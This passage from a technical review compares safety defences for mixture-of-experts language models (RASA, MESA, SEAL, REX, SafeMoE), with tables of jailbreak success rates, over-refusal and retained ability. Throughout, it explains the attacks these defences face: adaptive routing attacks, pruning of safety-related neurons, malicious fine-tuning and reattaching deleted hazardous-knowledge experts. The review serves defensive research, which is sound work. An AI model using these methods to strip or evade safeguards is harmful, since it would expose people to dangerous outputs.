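$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\bar p_l^{\,\text{ref}} \,\|\, \bar p_l^{\,\text{jail}}\bigr)$$

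The router step pulls the routing of jailbroken prompts towards that of refused ones. This should make it harder for new jailbreaks to reach the unsafe experts that selection misses. The step is also meant to counter a side effect of repairing experts, which changes the vectors that later routers read and can send harmless requests to experts that now refuse more. However, the loss compares averages, so if two jailbreaks shift routing in opposite directions, the shifts could cancel out.

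RASA alternates between the two steps for three rounds. On OLMoE, finding the experts takes about 20 minutes, and each round of training then takes about four minutes on four H100 chips.

### Near-perfect results on familiar jailbreaks

Liang and colleagues tested three jailbreaks on harmful requests that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless, before and after training on all three jailbreaks. The last column shows over-refusal, the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that each model refused.

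| Model | Garbled text | Nested story | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

On Mixtral, at least 97 per cent of replies were harmless after training, and over-refusal was about 19 per cent. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was slightly stricter and rated 93 to 96 per cent of replies harmless in the three OLMoE results.

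The defence also worked on new harmful requests from StrongREJECT, where OLMoE gave harmless replies to between 87 and 99 per cent of the jailbroken prompts, although these prompts used the same three jailbreaks as the training data. Protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks was much weaker. After training on the nested story alone, Qwen3 gave harmless replies to 2 per cent of the garbled prompts and 19 per cent of the persuasive ones.

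Jailbreaks spread over several messages were harder to stop. On a fixed set of human-written attacks, training on successful examples raised the share of harmless replies from 18 to 68 per cent in OLMoE and from 6 to 76 per cent in Qwen3. X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the model's replies, was harder still to stop. Against it, ordinary RASA raised OLMoE's share of harmless replies from zero to 20 per cent, and a version trained on whole conversations raised it to between 45 and 55 per cent.

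The main drawback was over-refusal. Qwen3's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from one in 20 to almost one in four. General ability seemed intact. OLMoE's score on school mathematics rose from 62 to 71 per cent, while Qwen3's fell from 94 to 92. Liang and colleagues don't regard the gains as real improvements, because RASA adds no general training data.

Retraining the experts provides nearly all of the protection. When the researchers trained only OLMoE's router, the share of harmless replies fell to 18 per cent on garbled text and 8 per cent on the nested story, both below the original model's rates. Steering jailbreaks towards the routes of refused requests did not restore the refusals, which is evidence against a strong form of the routing claim. The evidence is not decisive, because the loss matches average routing rather than the routing of each prompt.

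The benefit of the router step is less clear. Leaving it out raised over-refusal by an average of only 4 percentage points across six tests. In one of them, Qwen3 gave harmless replies to 90 per cent of the nested-story prompts after training on garbled text alone, compared with 50 per cent when the router step was included.

### Restoring the old routing

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each jailbroken prompt. They then made retrained versions of the model use the same experts while reading the prompt, but let them write their answers normally. If a model had become safer mainly through rerouting, this should undo much of the improvement. The table gives the percentage of harmless replies.

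| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested story | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, kept only 27 to 49 per cent of its improvement under the old routing, while RASA kept 89 to 96 per cent. In Mixtral, the fully fine-tuned model's share of harmless replies also fell by about 40 percentage points. Full fine-tuning evidently made the models' safety depend at least partly on the new routing.

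It is less certain that the router had learned to avoid unsafe experts. The fully fine-tuned OLMoE used the experts RASA selects only 15 to 18 per cent less often than the original did, compared with an 80 per cent fall in expert B's traffic in the toy example. Full fine-tuning also moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA did, measured by divergence, so restoring the old routing was a much bigger change for that model. Its experts had trained with the new routing and might work poorly with the old one even if none had been unsafe before. A fairer test would also change both models' routing at random by the same amount.

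The comparison model is also a poor example of ordinary safety training. Fully fine-tuned versions of OLMoE refused 72 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests on XSTest and scored only 1 to 37 per cent on school mathematics. Developers normally mix refusals with ordinary conversation in the training data, partly to prevent such damage. A model trained that way might rely less on rerouting.

Liang and colleagues found that using randomly chosen experts also stopped the training jailbreak, and they count this as further evidence of the shortcut. But the opposite result would have supported their method of choosing experts, so the finding does little to test the shortcut hypothesis.

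### What the repaired experts contribute

Liang and colleagues ran two further tests on OLMoE to check whether the selected experts account for RASA's effect. When they restored these experts' original weights, the share of harmless replies fell from 100 to 31 per cent. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92 per cent. When they copied only the repaired experts into the original model, the share rose from 10 to 74 per cent.

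The first test is weaker than it looks. RASA changes only the selected experts and the router, so most of the randomly chosen experts still had their original weights, and restoring them changed little. The second test is more informative because it shows that the repaired experts can produce most of the new refusals without the retrained router. But it does not show that the repaired experts would be enough by themselves, because the original model's attention and other experts already had safety training.

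Meng and colleagues had less success with a related approach on Qwen1.5-MoE. Training the ten highest-ranked routed experts lowered the attack success rate from 27.5 to 18.8 per cent on plain harmful requests, but only from 66.4 to 63.7 per cent on jailbreaks. They ranked the experts differently, used preference training and did not retrain the router, so this was not a replication of RASA. Even so, their findings suggest that RASA's results depend on more than the choice of a few routed experts.

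### An attack designed for RASA

Liang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack against their own defence. The attack adds text to a harmful request, optimised both to make the model comply and to route the request away from the repaired experts. It succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the original OLMoE, 60 per cent after full fine-tuning and 12 per cent after RASA.

This is good evidence that the defence does not fail as soon as an attacker tries to route around the retrained experts, but avoiding them may have been almost impossible in this test. In the single-jailbreak runs, RASA retrained most of the experts in OLMoE's first four layers. The router must choose eight of the 64 experts in each layer, so few or no routes through those layers could avoid all the retrained ones. An attacker might do better to look for text that makes the retrained experts comply. Liang and colleagues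 tested only one adaptive attack, on one model.

### Choosing more experts to carry safety

MESA is based on the claim that safety depends on too few experts. Sun and colleagues found that harmful requests used a narrower set of experts than general requests did, and concluded that many of the other experts could also learn to refuse. The difficulty is training them to do so without damaging their existing abilities.

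To find suitable experts, they fine-tuned different groups and measured the effects. Training the experts most used on safety prompts did little damage, but the gains were limited, which they attribute to those experts already being well trained in safety. Training rarely used experts caused much larger losses in general ability. They therefore favour experts that are busy but not the busiest. Let *f* be an expert's percentile rank on a mixture of safety and general prompts, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least. The cost of choosing it is

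$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

The constant α softens the penalty on the busiest experts. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the cost is lowest at

$$f = \frac{100-2\alpha}{3}$$

Sun and colleagues used α = 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the experts with the lowest penalty are at about the 20th and 27th percentiles, respectively. With α = 20, the penalty for the busiest expert is only 1.3 times the lowest, while the penalty for a rarely used expert at the 90th percentile is 23 times the lowest. The formula therefore discourages the use of rarely used experts far more than busy ones.

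Their theoretical argument against training rarely used experts is weaker than their experiments. It sets an upper limit on the expected loss of general ability that is proportional to $\bar p\,\Lambda$, where $\bar p$ is how often the expert runs and Λ is how sharply the loss can rise when its weights change. They assume that Λ grows like $\bar p^{-\gamma}$ with γ above 1, so the limit grows without bound as use approaches zero. The conclusion depends on that assumption, because if γ were 0.5, halving an expert's use would lower the limit by about 29 per cent. Even a high upper limit would not prove that the actual damage is large.

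### What optimal transport does

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving something from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost, such as moving earth from several heaps to several holes. MESA applies it to the router's probability, with a cost for each expert that receives some. The method also penalises departures from the existing routing. In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues describe keeping the cost low and preserving the routing pattern as competing goals.

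MESA uses this calculation twice. Before training, it finds the experts that should take on more safety work, and trains the top 15 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 per cent in Qwen3. During training, it calculates a target for the router on each safety example. If $P^{\text{ref}}_i$ is the original probability of expert *i*, $C_i$ is its cost, and ε sets how strongly the method preserves the old routing, the target is

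$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\left[\sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P^{\text{ref}})\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*_i \propto P^{\text{ref}}_i\,e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

In the earlier four-expert example, the router gave probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. With invented values of 1, 0, 0 and 2 for $C_i/\varepsilon$, the target probabilities become about 0.38, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.01. Probability moves from the first expert to the second and third, and the rarely used fourth expert gets even less than before.

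On general examples, MESA sets every cost to zero, so the target is simply the original routing. If $P(x)$ is the current router's output for an input *x*, and $T(x)$ is the target ($\pi^*$ for a safety example, $P^{\text{ref}}$ for a general one), the full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{safety}} + \gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(T(x)\,\|\,P(x))\bigr]$$

Here $L_{\text{safety}}$ rewards imitation of safe answers, and $\gamma_r$ sets the weight of the routing loss. MESA deliberately changes how harmful prompts are routed, whereas Kim and colleagues' penalty holds that routing in place.

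### MESA's gains and costs

Sun and colleagues compared MESA with supervised fine-tuning of the whole model and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. All three methods trained on the same 30,000 examples, half about safety and half about general helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to two sets of jailbreaks, followed by accuracy on school mathematics and on MBPP+, a coding test.

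| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | PAIR | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | None added | 43.4% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Supervised | 77.7% | 75.1% | 16.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GRPO | 44.1% | 55.3% | 59.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 90.9% | 73.5% | 66.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | None added | 75.3% | 66.8% | 96.7% | 75.6% |
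| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Supervised | 95.0% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 94.4% | 91.4% | 96.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 97.7% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 69.4% |

The case for MESA is strong on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it greatly improved safety without the collapse in mathematics that supervised fine-tuning caused. The case is much weaker on Qwen3, where GRPO, which takes no account of experts, was about as safe and equally good at mathematics. GRPO did better than MESA on the coding test MBPP+ but worse on another, HumanEval, where it scored 88.4 per cent and MESA 94.5. MESA also lowered Qwen3's score on a set of hard science questions from 54.0 to 49.5 per cent. The comparison includes no test of over-refusal, so some of the gain in safety may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

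Small differences in these scores mean little, because MESA scored 90.9 per cent on WildJailbreak in the main comparison and 96.9 per cent in another experiment, both on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the same cost constant.

The routing loss seems to matter more than the choice of experts for preserving ability. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3's selected experts and router without that loss, accuracy on school mathematics fell to 49.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent with it. Choosing experts by optimal transport made a smaller difference. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it gave 83.1 per cent safe replies on WildJailbreak and 61.0 per cent accuracy on mathematics, compared with 79.2 and 59.0 per cent for training experts that are used moderately often.

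### Tests of whether safety has spread

If MESA spreads safety across more experts, disabling a few should weaken safety less. Sun and colleagues disabled the five or ten experts most used on safety prompts, and found that the MESA model usually kept more of its safety than the original model or a version with only a small group of reinforced experts. The experts most used on a set of difficult jailbreaks also overlapped less with the original safety experts and more with those used for coding. This shows that the routing changed, but frequent use does not prove that an expert contributes to refusal.

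They also tried the attack by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, which fits a separate route to each harmful question. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, its success rate was zero after MESA, 15.4 per cent after reinforcing a small group of experts and 22.7 per cent after GRPO. But the rate was also zero after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not show that MESA's way of spreading safety is what stops the attack.

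The supervised model's result is hard to reconcile with the alignment shortcut. If full fine-tuning had made the model safe mainly by rerouting harmful requests, an attack that controls the route should have worked. Differences between the two studies may explain the conflict. Liang and colleagues used OLMoE, which has no shared experts, and restored the routing of jailbroken prompts. Sun and colleagues used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has shared experts that the attack cannot route around, and trained on a mixture of safety and general data. The shortcut may therefore occur only with some models and training data.

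### Repairing weak experts or adding safe ones

RASA assumes that jailbreaks succeed because they reach experts that handle them badly. It can fail if a new jailbreak reaches an expert that RASA has not repaired. MESA assumes that the model relies on too few experts to refuse, and that other experts can learn to refuse too. This defence can fail if an attack defeats many experts at once.

Spreading safety across experts helps most when they fail independently. Suppose any one expert can trigger a refusal, and an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of defeating each. With two experts, the attack defeats both 25 per cent of the time. With eight, it defeats them all only 0.4 per cent of the time. This advantage disappears if the same change to the residual stream defeats every expert.

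Both methods also fit the view that routing follows topic and refusal happens inside the experts. On that view, RASA would train refusal into experts that handle certain kinds of text, and MESA would do the same for experts in more subjects. Neither method would protect those experts from someone who could retrain them, as Zhang and colleagues did with RASET.

Retraining experts can still help even if refusal lies largely outside them, because their outputs feed into the same residual stream. Mixtral may be such a case, though the evidence is mixed. With a safety-related system prompt, steering all the selected experts in the layer that Marbut and colleagues had picked for whole-layer steering left most of Mixtral's refusals in place, but steering them at a freely chosen location made it answer more than half of the requests. RASA made Mixtral resistant to all three jailbreaks, so its experts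 can learn to refuse more, but this is weak evidence about where refusal was before the training.

The protection would be weaker against attacks on the rest of the network. Fine-tuning attention alone can remove most of a model's refusals, and subtracting the refusal direction at one layer can suppress a signal that many experts contribute to. Liang and colleagues tested RASA only against prompts, while Sun and colleagues tested MESA against prompts, disabled experts and altered routing. Neither group tested either of these attacks on the rest of the network, so it is unknown whether retrained experts would make them harder.

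## Defences built on shared, removable or specially trained experts

RASA and MESA retrain routed experts, which process a token only when the router selects them. Three other designs fix in advance how much safety depends on routing. SEAL trains only the shared experts, which run on every token. REX moves hazardous knowledge into extra experts that a developer can delete before releasing the model. A third method trains experts on harmful answers and relies on the router to combine them safely.

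### Training the experts that always run

Meng and colleagues argue that if the shared experts learn to refuse, a refusal signal will remain even when an attacker steers a request away from every safety-related routed expert. SEAL adds small trainable LoRA matrices to the shared experts and freezes everything else, including the router. In the four models they tested, these matrices amount to 0.06 to 0.25 per cent of the parameters. Merging them into the weights after training avoids any extra computation when the model runs.

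The training data are 41,251 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, each with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$. SEAL uses Direct Preference Optimization. If π is the model during training and $\pi_0$ the original model, the loss for a prompt *x* is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s|x)}{\pi_0(y_s|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_u|x)}{\pi_0(y_u|x)}\right]\right)$$

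Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference in brackets. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more probable, relative to the unsafe one, than it was under the original model.

To check that shared experts already play some part in safety, the researchers compared each neuron's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts. They counted a neuron as safety-related if the gap was more than two standard deviations above the average gap. The density of such neurons in shared experts was 0.63 times that in routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.86 times in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 0.88 times in DeepSeek-MoE and 0.89 times in GLM-4.7-Flash. Because shared experts have a slightly lower density of these neurons, the case for training them rests on the fact that they always run.

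A rough calculation shows how much that is worth. If a layer runs *n* shared experts and *k* routed experts of the same size, and the density ratio is ρ, the shared experts supply this share of the safety-related neurons that run on a token:

$$\frac{n\rho}{n\rho + k}$$

DeepSeek-MoE runs two shared and six routed experts on each token, while Qwen3.5 runs one shared and eight routed. Assuming that the chosen experts have an average density of safety-related neurons, the shared experts contain about 23 per cent of the safety-related neurons active on any token in DeepSeek-MoE and about 10 per cent in Qwen3.5, so most are in routed experts.

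A neuron's activation is also weak evidence of its influence. When Wu and colleagues disabled neurons in DeepSeek-MoE's shared experts, the model answered fewer harmful requests, so its refusals did not seem to depend on those experts. Yet SEAL had its largest effect on plain harmful requests in that model. The shared experts can evidently learn to refuse, even if refusal did not depend on them before.

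Attention also runs whatever the router chooses, so the argument that shared experts suit safety training because they always run applies equally to attention. Meng and colleagues compared shared experts with a few routed ones, but not with attention or with the whole model trained on the same data. Their results show that shared experts are a useful place to add safety, but not that they are the best one.

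### SEAL's results without pruning

The table gives attack success rates before and after SEAL, as judged by GPT-5-nano. For the last pair of columns, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples.

| Model | Plain requests, before | After | Jailbreaks, before | After | Malicious fine-tuning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% | 86.9% | 74.3% |
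| DeepSeek-MoE | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% | 77.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% | 53.2% | 47.1% |

SEAL lowers every rate, but its protection weakens quickly as the attack gets stronger. DeepSeek-MoE's drop of almost 53 points on plain requests also depends on an unusually high starting rate. Three other groups found that the same family of model failed to refuse only about 15 to 22 per cent of plain harmful requests, and the drop from that level would have been much smaller.

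The result against malicious fine-tuning is weak because a shared expert learns from every token. This helps SEAL teach the expert to refuse, but it also means harmful examples can change the expert just as thoroughly. Running the expert on every token protects against bad routing but doesn't prevent fine-tuning from changing the expert's weights.

Average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than a point. None of those tests measures over-refusal, so they don't show whether the added safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. With RASA, over-refusal rose even though general ability seemed intact.

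### The constraint in SEAL++

Training a model to refuse can disturb the safety it already has. SEAL++ tries to prevent this by penalising changes to the safety-related neurons, so that new refusal behaviour has to develop elsewhere in the shared experts. If Δ*W* is the change to one of the *M* trained weight matrices, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum \left\lVert \Delta W\,(I - C)\right\rVert_F^2$$

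*C* is a diagonal matrix with 0 in the positions of safety-related neurons and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying by *I* − *C* keeps only the part of the change at those positions. The penalty is the sum of that part's squared entries. Meng and colleagues expected that an attacker would have to disable more neurons, because the model would keep its old safety-related neurons and gain new ones.

The constraint made little consistent difference. SEAL++, which includes it, had a lower attack success rate than SEAL in eight of the twelve comparisons above, usually by a point or two. The only large differences came after malicious fine-tuning, when the rate was 13 points lower with the constraint on Qwen3.5 but 10 points higher on GLM. In GLM, SEAL also preserved more of the original safety-related neurons than SEAL++ did, although the constraint is meant to preserve them.

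Meng and colleagues also report that SEAL++ makes pruning attacks on DeepSeek-MoE at least 4.3 times as hard, measured by how many neurons an attacker must disable to reach a given success rate. But the 4.3 is a ratio of success rates, 73.7 to 17.3 per cent, at a fixed amount of pruning, so an attacker might need to disable ten times as many neurons to recover the original rate, or only slightly more.

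### Pruning the experts that SEAL leaves alone

An attacker who has the weights and knows that the shared experts are protected would naturally target the routed experts instead. Meng and colleagues tested this attack by disabling safety-related neurons in the routed experts only. The table gives the highest attack success rate across the pruning settings they tried.

| Model | Plain requests, original | With SEAL | Jailbreaks, original | With SEAL |
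|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 39.4% | 14.8% | 67.1% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 74.2% | 13.8% | 88.1% | 54.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0% | 25.5% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.9% | 13.2% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

The results for Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE are the best evidence for SEAL. SEAL's training changed none of the routed experts, yet the models still refused most plain requests after the attacker disabled neurons in those experts. The shared experts evidently made up for much of the loss.

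On Qwen3.5, however, SEAL made the attack more successful. Meng and colleagues point to the model's small shared expert, which has 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5-MoE. A shared expert that small might not make up for what pruning removes, but that alone would not make the model worse than before. They suggest that training the shared expert also changed the routing or the routed experts' activity in a way that weakened the model's existing safety. They did not test this explanation, and GLM also did slightly worse under jailbreaks, even though its shared expert is three times as large as Qwen3.5's.

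Pruning more neurons did not always help the attacker. After malicious fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-MoE with SEAL answered 84.5 per cent of requests when the attacker pruned only routed experts, but 46.3 per cent when the attacker pruned shared experts too. Meng and colleagues present the lower figure as a success for the defence. But they score off-topic output as a failed attack, so the extra pruning may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer.

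### Training shared and routed experts together

The lowest attack success rate that Meng and colleagues report for Qwen1.5-MoE is 4.8 per cent. In their abstract, they attribute it to adding SEAL to a router-level defence, but in the experiment they trained the shared experts together with the three highest-ranked routed experts and did not change the router's weights. They did not test SEAL with defences that harden the router, and they leave this to future work.

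| Experts trained | Plain requests, no pruning | Plain requests, both kinds pruned | Jailbreaks, no pruning | Jailbreaks, both kinds pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 26.3% | 66.4% | 54.1% |
| Three routed | 22.2% | 25.9% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| Shared | 13.1% | 16.6% | 56.5% | 50.1% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 48.1% |

On plain requests with both kinds of expert pruned, training the routed experts alone gained 0.4 points and training the shared experts alone gained about 10. Training both gained 21.5, so training each kind seems to reinforce the other's effect. The benefit did not extend to jailbreaks. With no pruning, training both kinds raised the jailbreak success rate by 5 points compared with training the shared experts alone.

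Training only the three routed experts produced a considerably weaker preference for safe answers than training the shared ones. The two sets had about the same number of trainable parameters, but fewer tokens reach a routed expert, so it is trained on fewer tokens in the same number of steps. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and teaches it not to share some of it. REX, which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe, aims to take the knowledge away. The difference matters because a harmful answer needs both willingness and ability:

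$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{knows enough} \mid \text{complies})$$

Refusal training makes a model less likely to comply with a harmful request, and a jailbreak makes compliance more likely again. If the knowledge needed to answer has been removed, the model may give a wrong answer even when it complies. Removal also affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a refusal can in principle depend on what the person is asking for.

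Jin and colleagues add eight new experts to every MoE layer of an already trained model. Each is a copy of an expert that runs more often on hazardous text, such as specialised biology papers, than on general text. They also weaken the experts they copied, which would otherwise compete with the copies for the same tokens.

They then train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the router. General text skips the new experts and can update only the original experts and the router. The original experts are therefore trained to handle general tasks without the new ones, and their hazardous knowledge fades because no training reinforces it.

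Two further losses teach the router to keep the streams apart. One raises the new experts' share of the routing weight on hazardous text and limits it on general text. The other acts on the choice of experts itself. If $h$ is the highest router logit among the new experts and $s_k$ the *k*-th highest among the original ones, this loss on general text is the average of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - (s_k - h)\bigr)$$

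It reaches zero once every new expert scores at least δ below the lowest-scoring original expert selected. After training, the new experts received 65 to 76 per cent of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, compared with 17 to 27 per cent before. REX thus trains a model to route more sharply by topic and uses that separation to decide what to delete.

### How much the removal achieves

After deleting the new experts, Jin and colleagues apply a cleanup called RMU, which pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction and holds those for general text steady. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of four-option questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The table shows the biology results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, along with its general knowledge scores on MMLU.

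| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% | not reported |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| Experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% | 63.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the cleanup contributes more than the deletion. With deletion alone, the model can still answer well over half of the questions. Cleanup alone comes within 10 points of the full method and loses less general knowledge.

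Jin and colleagues say that deleting the new experts lowers the biology score by 48.4 points, measured against the finished model with those experts put back, which scored 80.8 per cent. They conclude that the new experts hold the missing knowledge, but deleting them before the cleanup lowered the score by only 18.9 points, so the rest of the model must have held much of it too. The cleanup altered experts in just three early layers. Putting the new experts back may let hazardous text bypass the altered ones and reach knowledge that later layers still hold.

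The choice of which experts to delete matters. In Intern-S2, another MoE model, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79 per cent.

General knowledge fell mostly in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMLU's biology and health questions dropped from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, compared with a drop from 81.7 to 79.0 per cent on all other questions. The overall figure of 77.2 per cent therefore greatly understates the loss for a user such as a medical student. This loss is the equivalent of over-refusal for a method that removes knowledge, and it may be harder to detect because the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

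### Relearning after removal

Unlearning methods often suppress knowledge that later training brings back. Jin and colleagues tested this by training models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. The model that had received only the cleanup rose from 41.6 to 78.8 per cent on the biology test, close to the original model's score.

REX did much better in the test the researchers emphasise, where its score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent. They put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The router could then send biology-related tokens to the new experts, and deleting those experts removed whatever they had relearned. This procedure suits a developer who wants to continue training a model before releasing it.

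Someone who downloads the released model does not have the deleted experts, so the relevant result for an open-weight release is the 63.0 per cent in the table, which the reduced model scored after the researchers fine-tuned it directly. This is almost exactly its score before the cleanup. On Intern-S2 the two scores were also nearly the same, at 64.3 and 64.6 per cent. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. More of the cleanup's effect survived on Gemma 4 and on the cybersecurity version of the test, where the reduced Qwen3.5 rose only from 28.2 to 35.9 per cent.

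These tests cover accidental relearning. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the reduced model on hazardous material, as someone trying to restore the knowledge would. Restoring it should still be harder than getting a refusing model to comply, because the attacker needs suitable training data instead of a few hundred examples of compliance, but how much harder is unknown.

A developer can also keep the full model for approved users, such as biosecurity researchers. The developer would then have to guard the deleted experts, since anyone who obtained them could attach them to the matching base model and restore most of its score.

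### Leaving safety entirely to the router

In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach to SEAL. They start from a dense model, Mistral-7B, and create experts by training up to 18 LoRA adapters on harmful answers, one for each category of harm, such as cybercrime. They then freeze the adapters and the base model and train only a router in each layer, using 800 GPT-4 answers that are safe but more helpful than a bare refusal. They call the method SafeMoE, but it is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' penalty on routing drift.

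For each token, the router picks two adapters and adds their weighted outputs to that of the base model's own weights *W*:

$$\text{output} = Wx + \sum_{i \in S} w_i E_i(x)$$

The adapters were trained only on harmful answers, but the router can combine them in ways that never occurred in training. With 18 adapters, it can choose from 153 pairs in each layer, and it chooses again for each token. On harmful prompts from the same collection as the training data, GPT-4o judged 90.8 per cent of the model's answers safe, compared with 17.4 per cent for Mistral-7B. The answers scored 8.1 out of 10 for informativeness, and the model rarely refused harmless requests.

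In a control experiment, Hashemzadeh and colleagues replaced four trained adapters with random ones and trained only the router. The judge still counted 80.5 per cent of answers as safe, compared with 83.5 per cent for the trained adapters on the same categories. But the answers scored only 1.1 for informativeness, so most were probably irrelevant text, which the judge counted as safe. The adapters supply the content, and the router steers the model away from harmful uses of it.

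No other part of this system has learned to be safe. If the adapters do not run, only *Wx* remains, and the model is the original Mistral-7B, which gave safe answers 17.4 per cent of the time. If they run without a suitable router, they push the model towards the harmful answers they learned. In the closest test of that case, a single adapter was trained on the harmful and safe examples together, with no router, and only 9.5 per cent of the answers were safe.

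Even changing the routing rule can remove the protection. Choosing an adapter for each token gave 84 per cent safe answers, but choosing one adapter for the whole answer, based on the last token of the prompt, made the model's answers unsafe.

This system is designed to refuse only if its router makes the right choices, so it is a useful comparison for ordinary MoE models. When Fayyaz and colleagues steered the routers of four ordinary models, each still replied safely to most of one set of harmful requests. If the models' safety had depended wholly on routing, steering should have removed nearly all of it. Ordinary safety training evidently leaves some refusal in parts that the router does not control, or in so many experts that steering misses some of them.

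Depending entirely on the router is less of a problem when outsiders can only send prompts. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 1 per cent of requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and on 25 per cent of those from the collection used in training. An attacker with the weights could bypass the router or merge the harmful adapters into the base model. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and have not released the adapters, because anyone who downloaded the complete system would get components trained to produce harmful answers.

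## Whether a defence can hold against an attacker who knows it

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far with attacks designed for unprotected models. In two tests that went further, RASA mostly withstood an adaptive attack, but SEAL made one model more vulnerable to pruning attacks.

A defence's success in blocking older attacks is weak evidence that it is robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients or human testers. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adapted search raised the success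 rate to more than 95 per cent.

None of these attacks relied on routing, so MoE models share the problem with dense ones. A router that looks robust against one attack can also be vulnerable to a stronger one. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a video classifier that was trained to resist attacks and kept over 42 per cent accuracy under a standard attack on its router. A new attack on the same router was nearly 20 per cent stronger.

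### Abrupt switches and smooth penalties

In top-k routing, a small change in the router's probabilities can abruptly change which experts run, but the usual penalties on routing are smooth. Kim and colleagues' drift penalty and the router loss that Liang and colleagues use both push these probabilities towards a target, but neither fixes which experts run.

A short calculation shows how small the drift must be to guarantee the same experts. Let $p_{(k)}$ be the probability of the lowest-ranked expert that runs, and $p_{(k+1)}$ that of the next one down. An expert can replace another only if their probabilities together move by at least the gap between them. Pinsker's inequality limits the total movement to $\sqrt{2d}$ for a drift of *d*, so the set is certain to stay the same only if

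$$p_{(k)} - p_{(k+1)} > \sqrt{2d}$$

In GPT-OSS-20B, the four chosen experts hold about 15 per cent of the probability and the other 28 hold the rest. With those averages, the gap is at most about 0.007, so the penalty guarantees that the same experts run only if the drift stays below about 0.000025. The same experts may well run at a higher drift too.

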